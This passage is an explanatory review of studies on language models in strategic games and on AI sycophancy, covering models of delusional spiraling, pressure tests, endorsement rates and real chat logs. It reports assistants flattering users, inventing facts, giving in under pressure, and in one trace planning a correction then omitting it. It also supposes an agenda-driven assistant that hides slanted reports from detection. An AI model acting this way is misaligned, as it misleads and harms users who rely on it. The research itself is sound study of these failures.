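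For players who don't know the end, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose that both cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. With a probability *δ* of another round each time, cooperation is worth at least as much as defection if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when *δ* is at least one half. The models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of valid moves right through the 15th round. That is consistent with strategic play and also with a fixed habit of cooperating, so this game can't tell the two apart.

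The audit also found that a limit on answer length had left some replies empty, and that the software had recorded these as moves. As a result, it counted 1,498 of the 1,920 prisoner's dilemma moves by the model Kimi K2 as defections. Such errors caused most of the apparent decline in cooperation over the rounds.

A second game tested bluffing. Each player gets a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. A correct challenge earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 2, so in equilibrium a third of the claims open to challenge are bluffs, and a player with a number of 3 or less bluffs two thirds of the time. The AI models' actual rates ranged from 11 to 73 percent. None of the equilibrium models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried predicted the AI models' choices better than the assumption that each AI model bluffs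 at its own fixed rate.

They also described the same game to two of the models in different words.

| Bluffing with a number of 3 or less | Original story | Formal description | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

In the first release of the paper, a software error produced zeros for all the reworded versions. In the corrected figures, wording matters a great deal for one model and hardly at all for the other. The cause of the difference isn't clear, because only the original story used the word "bluff" and the other two versions also displayed the range of allowed claims more prominently.

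In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents exchange messages before each move. They paired each of four language models with a copy of itself and told every agent to be either cooperative or selfish. Across 26,880 games, the agents sent ordinary sentences, lists of ten numbers with no agreed meaning, or nothing. Some games were single encounters, and others lasted ten rounds, a length both agents knew in advance.

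When told to communicate by numbers, all four models favored a small set, often taken from the payoffs, and repetition usually narrowed it further. The agents' moves varied with the numbers their partners sent but, in single encounters, not with random numbers that the researchers inserted in the same format. The partners' numbers therefore carried some information, although a person would struggle to say what. Their effect on cooperation differed in size and direction across models. Communication tended to reduce cooperation in pairs with a selfish agent, but Buscemi and colleagues found no pattern that would predict how a new model would behave.

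None of these experiments used the newest models, and all presented the situation as an explicit game, which users rarely do. Within those limits, the results are better explained by an assistant following a fixed rule that depends partly on wording than by one working out an equilibrium. GPT-4o-mini, for example, bluffed eight times as often when only the description changed. A more direct test would change the payoffs and keep the wording the same. If the penalty for a wrong challenge in the bluffing game were 4 points instead of 2, challengers would be indifferent between challenging and not when half of the claims they could challenge were bluffs, so strategic players should bluff more often.

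## How a flattering assistant moves a user's beliefs

An assistant that follows a fixed rule can still lead a user far from the truth if its answers depend on her opinions and she learns from them. Since 2025, journalists have described people who, after long conversations with a chatbot, became certain of outlandish things, such as that they had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether sycophancy could cause such *delusional spiraling* even in a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

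### Four steps, repeated a hundred times

The user in their model is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vaccine is dangerous. In this example, the vaccine is safe. At the start of each round, the user voices an opinion drawn at random from her current belief. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the vaccine is dangerous, she has a 30 percent chance of saying that it is. The assistant then privately looks up a few facts, such as a study that found no link to a disease or a report of a child's bad reaction. It tells her one of them, and she updates her belief before the next round.

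An impartial assistant picks the fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever fact will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. In one version of the model, the sycophantic assistant may invent the fact, and in another it can only choose among true ones. The parameter *π* is the probability that the assistant flatters in a given round instead of answering impartially.

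In the simulations, the user starts with 50 percent confidence in the false view. The assistant finds two facts per round, and each points toward the truth with probability 0.6. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of *π* from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the false view ever reached 99 percent.

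Their first user is *naive*, meaning that she assumes the assistant is always impartial. If it really is impartial, she almost never spirals. If it may invent facts, the rate of spirals is significantly higher even at *π* = 0.1, and it reaches one half at *π* = 1. An assistant that always flatters and may invent facts gives her no information about the vaccine, so she is equally likely to become sure of either view. Chandra and colleagues say that the first opinion she voices decides which view she ends up with, but with their numbers it predicts this only about three times in four, because she sometimes voices the other opinion in the next few rounds and her belief reverses.

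False information causes some of this damage even without flattery. In another simulation, the assistant invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the flattering assistant did at every value of *π* above zero.

The title's phrase "ideal Bayesians" describes the naive user too favorably. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she is certain that the assistant is impartial, so no amount of flattery can change that belief.

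### When every fact is true

An assistant that never invents anything causes fewer spirals, but the rate still rises with *π*. The simplest case to calculate is an assistant that always flatters. It has two facts, each of which supports the false view with probability 0.4. If the user has voiced the false view, the assistant can support her unless both facts support the true view. If she has voiced the true view, the assistant reports a fact against it only when both facts support the false view.

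| What the user says | Flattering assistant reports a fact for the false view | Impartial assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| "It's dangerous" (false) | 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 | 0.40 |
| "It's safe" (true) | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.40 |

A user who gives the false view a probability of *q* voices it with that probability. Her chance of hearing a fact that supports it is therefore

$$0.64\,q+0.16\,(1-q)=0.16+0.48\,q.$$

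A naive user multiplies her odds on the false view by 3/2 after such a fact and by 2/3 after one that points to the truth. These two steps cancel, so her belief tends to move toward whichever view she hears more facts for. Facts for the false view are in the majority when 0.16 + 0.48*q* is above 0.5, or when *q* is above about 0.71. Above that point, she tends to move toward certainty in the false view, even though every fact she hears is true.

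Only three more facts for the false view than for the true one raise her confidence in the false view from 50 percent to 77 percent. From there, if the conversation has no time limit, she has a 57 percent chance of eventually reaching 99 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that chance is about 15 percent with the flattering assistant and 0.8 percent with an impartial one.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a similar picture in a mathematical model, where a user's biases and love of flattery create two stable states of belief, one of them delusional.

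If the assistant flatters only some of the time, the tipping point is higher, at

$$q=\frac12+\frac{5}{24\,\pi}.$$

For *π* = 0.6, the tipping point is 0.85. Below about *π* = 0.42 there is no tipping point, and the evidence always favors the truth on average. Flattery can still lengthen an unlucky run, which is why the simulations find extra spirals even at low values of *π*.

Better search could make a flattering assistant more misleading, even if everything it says is true, because the assistant has more facts to choose from. With five facts per round instead of two, an assistant that always flatters can support the false view 92 percent of the time when the user voices it, and the tipping point falls to 0.54.

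Other sources help a great deal. If the user also reads one impartially chosen fact elsewhere for every fact the assistant reports, the tipping point in the two-fact case rises from 0.71 to 0.92. With two outside facts per report, it disappears. The simulated users have no other source. This is probably the assumption that matters most when applying the model to real people, because most people, though not all, stay in contact with others.

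### A user who suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues also simulate an *informed* user, who knows how a flatterer picks its facts but not how often this assistant flatters. She starts out considering every value of *π* equally likely, and in each round she updates her beliefs about *π* and the vaccine together.

The table shows how much such knowledge helps her in the simplest case, where she knows that the assistant always flatters and never invents facts. The last two columns show the factor by which she multiplies her odds on the false view.

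| She voices | The fact supports | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false view | The false view | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| The false view | The true view | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| The true view | The false view | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| The true view | The true view | 0.67 | 0.76 |

She discounts support and pays close attention to contradiction, because a flatterer contradicts her only when it has found nothing better.

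In the simulations, spirals are much rarer for informed users than for naive ones, but sycophancy still causes some. When the assistant may invent facts, the spiral rate is significantly higher than with an impartial assistant for *π* from 0.1 to 0.5. It declines from 0.6 on because constant agreement is easy to detect. When the assistant is truthful, the rate is significantly higher from *π* = 0.2 upward, and informed users are misled more often than when the assistant may invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because choosing among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces.

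The danger to an informed user has a ceiling, however, which follows from the same reasoning as the martingale property described earlier. Suppose she interprets every report *s* correctly. If the vaccine is in fact safe, her odds on the false view are multiplied on average by

$$\sum_s \Pr(s\mid\text{safe})\cdot\frac{\Pr(s\mid\text{dangerous})}{\Pr(s\mid\text{safe})}=1.$$

Her odds start at 1, so their average stays at 1. If she reached odds of 99 to 1 with probability *r*, the average would be at least 99*r*, so *r* can't exceed 1/99. When she is unsure of *π*, the same limit applies to *r* averaged over the values she considers possible. As in Bayesian persuasion, an assistant whose rule she knows can make her more likely to cross a threshold, but it can't shift her belief on average.

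In this model, knowing the assistant's habits therefore removes most of the danger, so informed users are "vulnerable" only in a limited sense. A small increase in risk can still matter for a popular chatbot, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

Real suspicion may protect people less than the model implies. According to Chandra and colleagues, chat transcripts show that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose spirals the press covered, both came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them but kept spiraling. A user who knows that flattery exists may also still not know how much to discount each answer.

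### What planning would change

The flatterer in this model responds to the user's latest opinion without aiming for any particular belief or taking the next round into account, so a spiral is a side effect. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, draw a similar contrast between human and AI flattery. Skilled human flatterers take the initiative, for example by steering the conversation toward a topic that invites praise or endorsing a view before the other person has fully stated it, while chatbots mostly agree with opinions the user has already revealed.

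Suppose a truthful assistant planned ahead and wanted to support the user's stated opinion in as many rounds as possible. It can find a supporting fact in 84 percent of rounds once she is sure of the truth, but in only 64 percent once she is sure of the false view. Over a hundred rounds, it can agree with her 20 more times if she is sure of the truth, so it may do better to contradict her early and guide her toward the truth. An assistant that invents facts has no such reason to contradict her, because it can support any opinion in every round.

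A planner with a stake in the false view might report a fact for that view whenever it has one, regardless of what the user says. She would then hear such facts 64 percent of the time from the first round on. If she is naive, she will reach 99 percent confidence in it if the conversation goes on long enough, whereas the flatterer has a 15 percent chance of bringing her there. If she might be informed, the planner would hold back some of its slanted reports to avoid detection, much as the patient assistants in the Confidence Game bluff on only some hard questions.

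Researchers could tell a flatterer from an assistant with its own agenda by having users voice opposite opinions about the same question. The flatterer's answers would change with the user's opinion, while the other assistant would favor the same side both times. Training can also produce behavior that looks planned without any plan behind it. For example, models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback learned to manipulate only the users who rewarded manipulation.

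### How often assistants give in

Sycophancy tests of deployed assistants mostly measure how the assistant responds to the user, rather than how its replies change the user's beliefs. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a user who is confidently wrong, never concedes and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. The simulated user reads each reply, picks one of 24 tactics and writes a new one-sentence challenge. A judge model scores how firmly each reply holds the correct position, and the conversation ends in a *collapse* if the assistant asserts the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

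They used 100 questions with a false premise, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype.

| Collapsed by | False premise, turn 5 | False premise, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
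| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the false-premise figures include 2 to 8 questions that the model got wrong before any pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge and the simulated user, so its results may be biased. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

These percentages can only rise over time because collapsed conversations stay in the count. A more informative measure is the share of remaining conversations that collapse in each turn. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false premises, this rate is about 6 or 7 percent per turn up to turn 5 and about 4 percent afterward. Longer conversations seem to give it more chances to fail without making it more likely to fail in any given turn, although the questions it was weakest on also drop out first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rises from about 15 percent per turn to about 32 percent in turns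 6 to 10, which looks more like gradual erosion. Tang and colleagues also find that a weakened reply doesn't reliably predict a later collapse.

The simulated user's skill also affects how often the assistant collapses. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the adaptive user produced collapses in 50 percent of false-premise conversations by turn 5, compared with 20 percent for a fixed script. The assistant's position weakened in 44 percent of turns after an emotional appeal, and in 20 to 26 percent after appeals to logic, appeals to credibility, or plain pushback. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when the assistant was already wavering. Few real users argue for a false claim 25 times in a row, so the table shows how much pressure the models withstand but is weak evidence of how often they give in during ordinary use.

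Assistants can also agree with users without being pressured. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's behavior 48 percent more often, on average, than people who answered the same questions. They also endorsed it in 51 percent of cases in which a Reddit forum's community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

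In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether models agree with a user more when given context about that user. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. They then gave five models ten stories of everyday conflicts, adapted from the same Reddit forum, and counted the replies that didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The models received either no context, the student's past conversations, or a short memory profile extracted from those conversations.

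| | No context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the five models, a summary of the user had a much larger effect than the full record it came from. The summary came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the information about the user. Two models also became more agreeable after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the five is a current flagship model, but the larger effect of summaries is a concern for memory features, which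 usually rely on them.

The students also rated short explanations of political topics by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. The explanations moved closer to a student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those views from the conversations.

### Kindness without agreement

If a test counted every warm reply as a failure, developers could score better by making their assistants cold. Suppose a user believes the earth is flat and says her friends have just humiliated her for it. A good reply says that the earth is round and also responds to the humiliation. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) score these two parts separately in *FIGS*. They call it the *paternalism trap* when a model keeps to the facts but dismisses the person.

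The benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with five messages from an adaptive simulated user and five replies from the assistant. One rule is that the assistant must change its position when the evidence changes. If a manager insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose but offers no evidence, the assistant should keep saying that intent is unproven. If she then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the assistant must agree with her to pass.

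Pulipaka and colleagues find that eight widely used models either drift toward agreement or, when instructed to put accuracy first, become cold. The failure rates are probably higher than they would be in daily use, because the researchers built every scenario twice and, where they could, kept a version on which another model had failed.

### Agreeing to please, or updating on what she says

An assistant that gives in to a user's claim may be trying to please her, or it may be treating the claim as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* A model does *in-context updating* when it revises its answer in response to information in the conversation. This ability lets an assistant accept a correction or use a search result.

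In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were given multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong option was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was higher. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. The user still had some special influence, since the models followed her unsupported claims more often than those of a neutral third party.

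In another test, the models were told either that the user would see their answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases they were told that only correctness counted. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. If the models had been agreeing to win the user's approval in that conversation, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. Training on human approval may still have given them a habit of putting too much weight on users' claims, regardless of who sees the answer. Shapira and colleagues present their account as a refinement of that older explanation.

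Making a model less sycophantic may also make it worse at accepting corrections. In a comparison where half of the claims were correct, a user's claim changed Opus 5's answer 21 percent of the time and Sonnet 5's 78 percent. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it seems to resist claims in general rather than distinguish better between sources. Its rate was only 6 points higher for the trustworthy source than for the user, while Sonnet 5's was 20 points higher.

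The same trade-off appeared within single models. Instructing models not to be sycophantic also made them less likely to follow reliable sources. In open-weight models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy weakened several kinds of useful updating while leaving other abilities largely intact.

Updating could also explain why an assistant sometimes gives in after long pressure. Suppose an assistant is 98 percent sure of its answer, which is odds of 49 to 1, and each objection from the user divides those odds by 1.2. One objection hardly matters, but after 24 the odds are about 0.6 to 1, and the assistant thinks the user is probably right. The assistant's mistake is to count each objection as independent evidence when they all come from the same mistaken belief.

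The reasoning traces in SPINE are harder to reconcile with this account, because a model that had simply updated too far should have changed its reasoning as well as its reply. Four of the models write out reasoning before they reply. The correct position still appeared in that text in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses that could be checked, depending on the model and the kind of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

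Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the models choose to please the user goes beyond the evidence. A fact can appear in a trace without determining the answer, and the trace doesn't show why the reply departs from it. One of the two studies also tested only a single claim about an exam question, while the other used up to 24 challenges, many of them emotional. Excessive updating may explain most of the errors in the first study, and a trained habit of accommodation may explain more of those in the second. Running the 25-turn test with a private grader would help separate these explanations.

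### Whether users' beliefs change

In all of these tests, the user was either simulated or absent when the model answered. The best evidence about real users comes from three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it.

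Participants who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, or 25 percent higher. They were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about their own conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had talked to the disapproving model apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of the others.

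This is good evidence that an assistant's agreement changes people's judgments, but it doesn't show how much flattery moves them. The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving assistant persuading people they were wrong. The researchers also measured opinions right after one conversation, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over many conversations, as the spiral model requires.

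In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, and in this respect they resembled the naive user. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system made no difference to its influence, but this doesn't test the informed user, because someone can know that an adviser is a machine without knowing that it flatters.

Participants rated the endorsing assistant 6 to 9 percent higher on moral trust, which covers integrity, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. This is the opposite of what happens in Morris's model, where praise makes a user more suspicious. If users trust an assistant more when it flatters them, a provider's concern for its reputation gives it no reason to reduce the flattery.

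The only evidence on beliefs that develop over weeks comes from records of real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people, with 390,447 messages. Most of the logs came from members of a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labeled 15 percent of the users' messages and 29 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

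They then estimated how much a delusional message from the user or the chatbot raised the odds of further ones from each. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long, and it was the stronger of the two after about two turns. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on its own later messages, which is plausible because its earlier messages remain part of its input.

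A version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fit the data much worse. This supports the view that the user and chatbot influence each other, as in the model of Chandra and colleagues, with the addition that the chatbot's earlier agreement keeps reinforcing its later agreement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that the chatbots in its logs attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages, for example by telling a user that her idea could be worth billions.

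Mehta and colleagues caution that prediction over time doesn't prove cause. Something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could make a user's messages more delusional for days and draw similar replies from the chatbot. The sample leaves out everyone whose chatbot flattered them without serious harm, so it can't show how often flattery leads to delusion. Because the labeling model read the three preceding messages along with each one it labeled, a delusional message from the chatbot may have made the user's reply look more delusional than it was.
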